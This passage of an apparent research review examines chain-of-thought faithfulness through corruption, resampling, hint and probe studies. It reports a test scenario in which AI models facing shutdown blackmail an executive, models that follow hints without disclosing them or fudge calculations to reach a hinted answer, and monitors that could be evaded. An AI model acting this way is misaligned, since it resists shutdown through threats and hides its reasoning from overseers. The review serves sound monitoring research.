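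The evidence that the position effect disappears at 32 billion parameters is weaker. Garcia reports damaged-trace results for that model only without the answer line, and in that condition damaging the last third has little effect on smaller models too. Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, lost no accuracy from damage at any position, even with the answer line. Researchers therefore can't use model size to decide whether the control is necessary.

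### The question-only control

If a model can answer from the question alone, damage to the trace may have no effect even on a model that normally reads its trace carefully. Garcia therefore requires a study to show first that the trace helps:

accuracy with the intact trace − accuracy with the question alone > ε

A drop at position P counts as evidence that the model relies on P only if accuracy with the trace exceeds accuracy without it by at least ε, the smallest gap that matters in practice, and a statistical test rejects the possibility that the two accuracies are equal. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B passed easily, scoring 97% with the trace and 6% without. On the synthetic problems it scored 18% and 8%, a gap that could be chance with 60 problems, so its results there are only suggestive. Phi-3-mini passed with 80% against 23%.

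*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks and found that corrupting the reasoning did not change accuracy. Asking for reasoning also did not improve accuracy over direct answers, so there was no benefit for the corruption to remove. The researchers could not make this comparison for the closed models because they did not record those models' accuracy without reasoning. The study concludes that the visible reasoning is largely decoupled from the answer. That may be right for these questions, but the result is weak evidence of how the same models would use a trace on problems they can't answer directly.

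The same difficulty affects a study of a larger set of frontier models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the responses of 16 models, pasted the remaining sentences into a new prompt with the original question, and asked for the answer again. They call the share of removals that change the answer "necessity". When GPT-5.4 judged whether short reviews were positive or negative, its necessity was 0.1%, and they describe its reasoning as decorative. But the review was still in the prompt, and a capable model can judge a short review without the reasoning.

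They consider the objection that several steps might each be enough to support the answer, but their reply fails. With just two sufficient routes to the answer, removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity is already zero. They argue instead that necessity is at most 1/k if a trace contains k independent routes, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply an implausible 1,000 routes.

High scores in this study may also be misleading. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% on the same reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave it the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned its original label only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible labels would have matched about half the time. A likely explanation is that most of the replies were empty or unreadable and the software counted them as changed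 answers.

Their question-only test also gave an odd result, with Kimi-K2.5 scoring between 0% and 3% on the two-label task without reasoning, far below chance. They tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning, but a score that low points to a failure in collecting or reading the answers.

They found one fault of this kind themselves. Their first program for reading answers about news topics picked up category names that Claude Opus had mentioned only in passing. Correcting the program lowered the model's measured necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

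### A protocol in three parts

Garcia proposes three requirements for corruption studies. Researchers should include a question-only control, report where the traces state the final answer, and damage the beginning, middle and end separately, reporting all three results. The answer's location matters because a fixed position across a benchmark is a potential confound. If the traces end with an answer line, Garcia recommends running the whole set again without it. If a position is no longer important in the second run, its importance in the first was due to the answer line.

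For the baker's problem, the researcher would first give the model only the question. If the model answers 9, that problem can't show whether the model used the trace. If it fails, she would test each third of the trace twice, first with "The answer is 9" at the end and then without it.

Comparing steps within the same trace helps to interpret small effects. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) damaged a flagged step, a step at most two places away, and a randomly chosen step in each of 1,733 cases. Damaging the flagged step changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, while damaging either of the other two lowered it by only about 2 points. The flagged steps did matter less, but most single steps mattered very little, so the near-zero change is not proof that the flagged steps did nothing.

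### A study in which the answer statements hardly mattered

Wang and Wei reached an apparently different result in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*. One model wrote an explanation, the researchers inserted it into a second model's context as an assistant reply, and the second model gave the answer. In some of the eight pairings, the same model filled both roles. The models came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and each condition on the three main multiple-choice benchmarks covered 1,500 questions.

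When they deleted the answer-declaring sentences mentioned earlier, accuracy showed no detectable change on two of the benchmarks and changed by about half a point on the third. They also cut progressively more from the end of each explanation, and accuracy declined almost linearly. If the useful information had been in a closing statement, accuracy would have dropped sharply once the cut reached it.

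The order of the reasoning mattered little too. On a broad multiple-choice benchmark, one pairing scored 49.9% without the explanation and 84.2% with it. With the sentences in random order, it still scored 83.5%. Shuffling all the words lowered this to 69.6%, and shuffling blocks of three words, with the order inside each block intact, gave 78.3%. Wang and Wei measure how much of the loss from shuffling a given block length recovers:

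recovery(n) = (accuracy with n-word blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

For three-word blocks in this example, the result is 8.7 / 13.9, or 63%. On mathematics, models often needed five-word blocks to recover half of the loss, perhaps because a useful fragment of mathematics has to keep quantities and an operator together.

In their interpretation, which they call local co-occurrence activation, the second model benefits mainly from the words in the explanation and which words are adjacent, and much less from the progression of the argument. Wikipedia passages of similar topic and length gave almost no benefit, so the subject matter alone is not enough. When Ballon and colleagues shuffled traces, much less of the benefit remained, but they shuffled tokens, which breaks up many words.

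The two designs mostly don't conflict, because deleting a true answer line is a different intervention from writing a false one. A model may not need the line but still follow it when it is there. In Garcia's main test, deleting the line lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on undamaged solutions only from 97% to 96%, though the same model usually followed a false line. The wrong-answer cues that Wang and Wei's models rarely followed are a different case too, because the cues replaced words throughout the explanation instead of adding a false conclusion at the end.

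Some disagreement remains about the effect of deletion. In another of Garcia's tests, replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence lowered accuracy from 95% to between 61% and 75%, depending on the sentence. Wang and Wei tested deletion on multiple-choice questions with newer models, while Garcia used arithmetic and mostly older, smaller models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The most direct test would be to add false answer lines to Wang and Wei's explanations.

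### Corruption studies on frontier models

Garcia tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers eleven commercial models, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini tested each model on 30 problems with four kinds of damage, for a total of 1,320 trials: a wrong calculation, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In the companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini specifies that the errors went into the model's own trace and that the model then had to give two answers, one that follows the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch.

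By this test, the models were faithful to the trace in 56.1% of trials. The newest models scored 67–69%, older ones 50–59%, and the smallest 35–42%. In about a fifth of trials, the answer did not change even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request.

Garcia finds that larger models resist a false answer line, while Saffarini finds that newer and larger models follow a damaged step more often. These trends do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. Saffarini's prompt tells the model to follow the corrupted reasoning, so a high score may partly reflect how well the model follows that instruction and works the error through to a new result. The reported figures show that an error in a step can change a frontier model's answer, but they don't show whether the answer-line confound extends to such models, because they include neither question-only accuracy nor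 a comparison with and without an answer line.

Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. They said it did in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. When the traces used a template with the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", the apparent detection rate rose above 95%, because the task then only required matching a piece of text.

Models can do better when they are allowed to continue the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cut the trace immediately after a damaged step and let the model write the rest. The model corrected the error in 27% of the continuations. In others it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which the paper calls silent bypass, or carried the error through to a wrong answer. A correction and a silent bypass end in the same answer, so a researcher who records only the answer can't tell them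 apart. Only the correction shows that the model read the damaged step and responded to it.

### Text the model would not have written

All these edits insert off-policy text into a trace. Text is on-policy if the studied model generated it in the same context, and off-policy otherwise. A sentence that a researcher writes is off-policy, and so is a sentence taken from another of the model's traces, because the model generated it after different text.

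An off-policy edit can have effects unrelated to its content. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), nine reasoning models resumed their own traces after various changes, on 600 problems they could all solve. Changes of style, as well as errors, could make it harder for the models to recover.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of text directly. It used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at five o'clock. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. A related scenario was about whistleblowing, in which the model reports private information to others.

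The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such behaviour, for instance by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

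The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. If the researchers had tried only handwritten sentences, they would have concluded that doubt in a trace has little influence on what these models do.

In the blackmail scenario, the models often reacted to off-policy sentences at first. The text right after the insertion showed a change of plan in 62–65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled sentences. The models presumably returned to their earlier plan later.

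Part of the difference may come from how well a sentence fits its context. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", follows a far-fetched idea about how someone might get a passcode. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct insertions using the model's token probabilities. These still worked less well than resampled sentences, so high probability alone does not explain why resampled text is effective.

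The result may not carry over to mathematics, the subject of most corruption studies. On competition problems, handwritten sentences had no effect on the next stretch of text in only 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. A correction such as "check the sign" probably depends less on context than a doubt about a plan does. So the near-zero effects are a reason to distrust edits in decision-making scenarios, but they don't discredit Garcia's arithmetic results.

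Another possible explanation is that models recognise tampering and discount it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* and found little sign of this. Without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning, they did only modestly better, and on two of three benchmarks most results were not significantly above chance even when the second half of the trace was missing. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

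Models could almost never locate a deleted or paraphrased step, but when told that their trace contained an irrelevant inserted sentence, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. Models may still respond to an odd sentence without being able to report it, so this evidence rules out only deliberate discounting.

### How resampling measures the effect of a sentence

Resampling can also measure the importance of a sentence that the model wrote itself. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. At each sentence S, they kept everything before it, let the model write a new continuation, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the outcomes of continuations that began with a different idea, T, with the outcomes when S was present:

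importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The outcomes were six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

A model may express the removed idea again a few sentences later, which makes the removal seem to have no effect. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared, and they call the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea did not reappear.

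All types of sentence seemed about equally important in the simple version, but in the stricter version, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had an importance of only about 0.001–0.003 and disappeared after one to four rounds. The outcomes were nearly the same without them, although a reader of the trace might take the wish to survive as the motive for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues add that this doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model, because they analyzed only text.

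Resampling and corruption also give very different estimates of the effect of answer statements. In another resampling experiment, Qwen3-8B read job applications and decided whether to offer an interview. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier reasoning had already made a refusal almost certain. "But the question is whether to interview" had a larger effect, raising the chance of an interview by up to several percentage points. In Garcia's experiments, the answer line had the greatest effect because Garcia changed it without changing the reasoning that led to it.

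### What the extra cost buys

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence of a 50-sentence trace requires 5,000 continuations, and 20 such traces require 100,000 for each model, before any repeated rounds to measure resilience. Basu and Chakraborty's removal test needs about 15 short requests for a typical six-step response. Resampling also requires restarting a model mid-trace, and Napa and colleagues note that the providers of leading closed models don't offer this. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

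Resampling lets everything after a step change, so it measures how often the model would have reached a different answer if its reasoning had taken a different turn at that point. Editing a finished trace can't measure this because it holds the later steps fixed, although the model wrote them in response to the original step. Editing instead measures what the words of that step contribute when the model reads the trace to produce its answer.

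For the baker's problem, resampling at the first step would almost always produce 5 × 12 = 60 again, perhaps in different words. Resampling could show whether another approach leads to the same answer. Testing whether the model would detect an error like 5 × 12 = 61 requires an edit, because the model almost never makes that error itself. Edits are also the right test when the concern is how the model responds to text it didn't write, for example if a developer plans to insert reasoning from another model.

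Neither method guarantees that a single step will stand out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked the value of each step, meaning the expected outcome if the model continues from there. When the thinking model in that study reached a wrong answer, it got there gradually in 59% of cases, more than twice as often as it did suddenly. It was committed to the wrong answer from the start in only 12.4% of responses. If an answer builds up over many small steps, damaging any one of them may change little, even though the reasoning as a whole determined the result.

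## If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, is the omission a fact about the model or about the test?

Corruption and resampling change the trace. A hint test instead adds a clue to the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the trace mentions the clue.

Models from many developers follow hints without mentioning them when the hint is easy to use, so the omissions are real. The percentages that studies report are much less reliable, because they depend on the hint, the instructions, the part of the output that the researcher reads and, above all, what the judge accepts as a mention. One judge ranked a model first out of twelve, while another judge ranked it seventh using the same traces.

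### How a hint test works

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. If that option was C, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Three others said that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation, that the automated grader expected C, or that C came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Another put C in an answer field among some metadata. The sixth added no text and moved the wrong option to position A.

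Young took these types from a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. Young reports that, in that study, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A hint counts as followed if the model's answer changes to the hinted option. Two rates then describe the result:

follow rate = followed hints / all runs with a hint

unmentioned share = followed hints that the trace does not mention / followed hints

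The mention rate, which many studies call faithfulness, is one minus the unmentioned share. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, published counts that show how the two rates work. Qwen3-32B answered 500 school-science questions with each of these hints:

| Hint | Followed | Followed and not mentioned | Follow rate | Unmentioned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
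| Professor's opinion | 84 | 55 | 16.8% | 65% |
| Answer in metadata | 156 | 147 | 31.2% | 94% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all runs in which the hint changed the answer but was not mentioned in the trace. This was 11% for the professor hint and 29% for the metadata hint.

The formulas assume that the hint caused every switch, but a model may also change its answer because of random sampling or because any added text disturbs it. If such a switch lands on the hinted option, the model has not followed the hint and its trace need not mention it, yet the test still counts an omission. If 10 of the 84 switches to the professor's answer happened this way, the hint would be unmentioned in 45 of the other 74, or 61%.

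Guessing causes a similar problem in Anthropic's version, where the clue gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. The model might have guessed correctly on its second attempt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers and no answer options, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

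### Two judges of the same traces

In Young's test, the models followed a written hint 10,276 times. Young used two methods to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The first searched the trace for 38 patterns such as "professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The second used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The acknowledgement rate was 82.6% with the first method and 69.7% with the second.

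A companion paper, Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows how much the gap varied between hints:

| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

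For the professor hint, 883 traces satisfied only the first method and 2 satisfied only Sonnet. Young describes a typical disagreement, in which the trace notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports also arriving at B. The first method's search finds the mention of the hint. Sonnet was instructed to accept a trace only if the hint was a reason for the answer, and this trace gives the chemistry as the reason.

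Both readings are defensible, depending on what the reader wants to know. A reader can learn from the trace that a hint was present, but may be misled about why the model chose B, because the model chose a different answer before it saw the hint. Sonnet's rule scores this trace the same as one that never mentions the professor.

The higher figure also mixes the two criteria. The search counts a bare mention, while the panel followed the same stricter instructions as Sonnet, so 82.6% is the share of traces that passed either test. The panel also received only 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly a thousand tokens, while Sonnet received 8,000 with the middle cut out. Median trace lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed a late mention in a long trace.

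The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the search and panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. However, Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed since then.

Young had no human labels to show which judge was closer to a person's reading. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 cases by hand, and their automated judge agreed with them on 80. For mentions of the hint, however, the judge's precision was 36% and its recall 31%. This implies that the annotators found 16 mentions, and that the judge caught 5 of them and reported 9 that the annotators had not found. A judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed on 84 cases. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two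 of their analyses using only traces with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

### The thinking section and the final answer

A third paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), searched the thinking section and the final answer separately for keywords. Of 10,506 followed hints, 32.4% were mentioned in both places, 55.4% only in the thinking section, 0.5% only in the answer, and 11.8% in neither. Searching only the answers would therefore give an omission rate of 67%, while searching only the thinking sections would give 12%.

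*Lie to Me* interprets this gap as suppression: models recognise the hint's influence but leave it out of what the user sees. A more ordinary explanation is the answer format. The study's system prompt asked for the final answer "as a single letter", and a model that replies only "C" cannot also mention the hint. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking sections and in none of its 819 answers, as one would expect from a model that follows the formatting instruction closely.

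The keywords probably also widen the gap. They include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in ordinary reasoning, and a long thinking section is more likely to contain them than a short answer. It still makes sense to read the thinking section, because far more hints appear there.

### Telling the model that someone is watching

If omissions were a choice, one might expect a warning about monitoring to reduce them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 11 models. The share of responses that mentioned the hint was 20.7% with a plain instruction to think step by step and 21.8% when the prompt added that researchers were monitoring and logging the reasoning. Chance could easily produce this difference.

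An instruction to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%. But under the same instruction, 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint also counted as reporting one. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the misleading hints more often.

These rates are not comparable with Young's because they cover every response, including those in which the model ignored the hint and solved the problem. In those responses, leaving out the hint conceals nothing about how the model reached its answer. The scoring also used a crude keyword list that included "hint", "metadata" and "notice", so a response such as "I notice no hints here" would count as reporting the hint. That may explain part of both the 100% and the 68.2%.

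When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hint and chosen not to report it. However, the question containing the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first detected the hint when asked about it.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, found that how the information reaches the model also matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool call than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. To test the effect of a monitoring notice, they instead measured the share of all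 responses to a cue that followed the preference without recording the decision. This share was higher for tool results than for user messages in every model, and the notice changed the gap between them by at most 7 points.

This matters for agents, which get much of their information from tools. The absolute rates need caution because each scenario had cues towards both of two opposing sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. The measured follow rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but some answers may still have matched by chance. The comparison between tool results and user messages is more reliable than the rates, because a second judge reproduced it despite finding recorded decisions more often in every model.

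### A base model that seemed to conceal

An omission can also come from a trace that contains no usable reasoning. In a July 2026 case study, Dhoot tested OLMo-3 at four training stages. The test used 100 questions with a wrong answer in the metadata and collected 20 replies to each. The first stage was the base model, trained only to continue text. The next three added training on examples, then on preferences between replies, then reinforcement learning.

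The base model followed the hint in about one reply in ten and had the highest unmentioned share of the four. When Dhoot inspected those replies, 85% were runaway text, often the question repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Another 9% gave the answer before the "reasoning", and 6% had an empty trace. None of this is concealment in any useful sense, but a judge that can only assess whether the trace refers to the hint will mark each one "no", and the formula counts that as an omission.

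The base model had no chat template, so it also needed a different prompt, written as a document with three worked examples. The drop in unmentioned hints after the first round of training was the largest change Dhoot measured and the hardest to interpret.

After training on examples, the share of unmentioned hints was 43%, and the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the metadata, and openly chose the hinted option. After preference training, the share rose above 50%. In 42% of the cases, by Dhoot's estimate, the model now changed constants or dropped minus signs until the calculation produced the hinted option. A single concealment figure can't distinguish these traces, which contain misleading reasoning, from a page of repeated text.

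### Hints that take work to use

All the hints so far state the answer outright, so a model can use them without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is why models don't mention them. If a hint requires a calculation that the model can't do without written steps, those steps have to appear in the trace, where a monitor can see them. Their experiments covered only Gemini models.

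Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The simple hint put a wrong answer in the metadata. A typical complex hint numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. Since X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted answer is C. For each model they calculated:

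Δ = share of runs that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that choose the same option with no hint

For simple hints, Δ was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 0.03 to 0.38 (GPT-5.5). For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models. The largest value was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its traces almost always showed the working.

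The judge's task differed between the two conditions, as the prompts printed in Dhoot's earlier write-up show. For simple hints, the judge checked whether the trace referred to or relied on the supplied answer, and for complex hints, whether it carried out the calculation. A trace could pass the second test without acknowledging that the calculation came from a hint, so some of the improvement may come from the change in criterion.

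Dhoot and colleagues point out that the drop in how often models follow hints has more than one possible cause. A model may skip a complex hint because it can't use it silently, or because it is less inclined to use it once it has to reason about it. The models could almost always decode the hints when directly asked to do so with reasoning, so inability to decode them is an unlikely cause.

They also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode five families of complex hint, by subtracting its accuracy without reasoning from its accuracy with it. The results varied widely. Most models needed to write out long multiplications, for example, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. But even when a model could decode a hint silently, the rate at which it followed the hint without acknowledging it never exceeded 30%. So models can't be showing their working only because they need to.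 Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made it a habit, and warn that further training against a monitor could remove it.

### A trace can omit the hint and still give it away

METR had reached a similar result with 131 clues of varying difficulty, and it stated two explicit criteria. Under the strict definition, the trace must acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed definition, the trace only has to show every major step of working the clue out. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace meets only the relaxed definition.

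Models often failed under the strict definition, even with complex clues, but almost never under the relaxed one. METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 traces where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning.

The experiment needed an artificial prompt to produce enough cases in which the model used a clue. Without that prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and kept working on the original problem. So the result shows what traces look like when a model uses a difficult clue, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would use one without such a prompt.

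METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could tell if the model had used a clue, given the problem, the trace and the answer but not the prompt. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that the model could read at a glance, which most often go unmentioned in traces.

An answer without a proper solution is presumably easy to notice. That advantage depends on the test, because every clue in it answered a problem the model could not solve. A clue would be harder to spot if the model could have produced a convincing solution anyway. If one trace in a hundred used a clue, false alarms would also outnumber correct ones, with about 376 false and 99 correct in every 10,000 traces at these rates.

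### Does an omission make a trace unfaithful?

The dispute is partly about what an explanation should contain. Chen and colleagues counted an unmentioned hint as a failure of faithfulness, and later studies, including Young's, adopted the measure. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argued more broadly that researchers rely on traces too readily. It estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain-of-thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

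Zaman and Srivastava distinguish omission from unfaithfulness. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so what a trace includes may be accurate even if it leaves out the hint. They support this with two main experiments, plus corruption tests of the kind Lanham and colleagues introduced.

In the first, they drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for the small model Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but it stayed low with the metadata hint. They take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, and argue that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for the two hints would rise similarly.

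That argument is weak, because chance alone produces the same pattern. On their largest set of questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of followed hints and the metadata in 0.4%. If every sample had those same odds, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

professor: 1 − 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 95%

metadata: 1 − 0.996¹⁶ ≈ 6%

The experiment shows that an omission in one trace is not a fixed trait of the model. But a monitor normally sees only one trace, so it doesn't help the monitor that the model would have mentioned the hint in another sample.

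The second experiment is stronger. It separates two routes by which a hint x_h can raise the probability p of the hinted answer. Here x is the question without the hint, c is the trace written without it, and c_h is the trace written with it:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the trace that the model had written under its influence. With the professor hint, this trace still raised the probability of the hinted answer in the three smaller models, even though it never mentioned the hint. The trace therefore influenced the answer and did not merely justify a decision the model had already made.

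If the traces state the hinted answer, some of the effect could be copying, as in Garcia's experiments with answer lines. More importantly, a trace can carry a hint's influence and still mislead its reader. When OLMo-3 drops a minus sign to reach the hinted option, that false step may well affect the answer, but a reader would see only an arithmetic mistake. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the trace played no part in the answer, but they don't show that the omission is harmless for someone relying on the trace.

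### Which claims survive

Two findings hold across every change of judge and model described here. Models can follow a simple hint without acknowledging it, and unacknowledged use becomes much rarer when using the hint takes substantial work, at least while nothing in training rewards hiding that work. Both findings concern current models on questions with planted hints.

The evidence does not support treating a mention rate as a property of a model, or ranking models based on a single judge. It also does not support the claim that models know about the hint and deliberately withhold it, since format instructions, broken traces and leading follow-up questions can all produce the same results.

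The share of hint-following answers that don't mention the hint is probably the wrong number to minimise for monitoring. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method achieves a mention rate of 1 if the model is deterministic and an auxiliary model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. A developer could therefore do well on this measure for planted hints without learning whether the traces disclose other influences.

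## When a classifier can read the answer from a model's activations, has the model decided?

Hint tests show that a trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. To find out what a model has worked out by a given point, researchers can also read its activations instead of the text. This avoids asking the model for an answer, which can prompt it to guess.

On easy questions, activation probes can often predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning. This shows that the activations carry information about the answer, but not that the model has decided. When the reasoning supports a different answer, models often abandon the one a probe could read. On one kind of task, the probe mostly detected the name that the model was about to write.

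### Training a probe on a trace

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces activations for every token. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the activations at a chosen layer and position. She labels each example with the property she wants to predict, such as the model's final answer, and fits a simple classifier to the labeled activations. She then tests the classifier on questions she kept out of the training set.

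In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied this to addition, where every intermediate value is known. Dalton trained separate probes for each carry and each digit of the result, at all 32 layers of two versions of OLMo-3 and at several positions in the prompt and trace. With 7,744 classifiers, some will do well by chance, so Dalton fixed the settings in advance and reported results for every layer instead of only the best. Dalton also left out the result-digit probes at the tokens where the model writes its answer, since those tokens already contain the digit.

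An attention probe reads all the tokens so far instead of just one. It forms a weighted average of their activations:

z = Σₜ aₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and aₜ is a weight the probe learns. The probe predicts the answer from z. For *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire trained one such probe per layer. They cut off the training traces at random lengths so that each probe would work at any point in a trace. The label was the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct.

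The probes were tested on 528 held-out questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions with four options each. For DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that read a single token was right 32% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### What shuffled labels rule out

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training examples or by computing part of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same in training and testing, so a probe could score well only by memorising the words. If a probe scored well on the control task, its success on the real task would be weak evidence about the model.

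*Reasoning Theater* used a different control, training the same attention probe on random answer letters. This probe scored 28%, about chance. The paper concludes that the real probe extracts existing information instead of computing the answer itself, but the control can't show that, because random letters for one set of questions contain no information about the letters for another set. Even a probe that could solve the questions would have scored at chance. The result mainly makes a leak between training and test data less likely.

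Shuffled labels can also reveal when a probe can beat chance without information from the activations. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe to predict which wrong option a model would mention next. With shuffled labels, it still scored 43%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others. Following a rule they had set in advance, Han and colleagues did not use the result as evidence.

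Varying the probe's size tests for memorisation more directly. On another task, Han and colleagues trained four probes on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 96% for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed between 16% and 19%, about chance, so the larger probes had only memorised more.

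Beating chance may not be enough either, because the label can sometimes be predicted from the text alone. *Before the Choice* (2026) compared an activation probe with a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the option the model had picked. The baseline scored 0.195 and the probe 0.020.

### Early answers on easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* bases its main claim on comparing the probe with forced answers and with a separate monitoring model that read the partial trace. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answers were well above chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

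The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement along the trace. A value near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap between the benchmarks was smaller.

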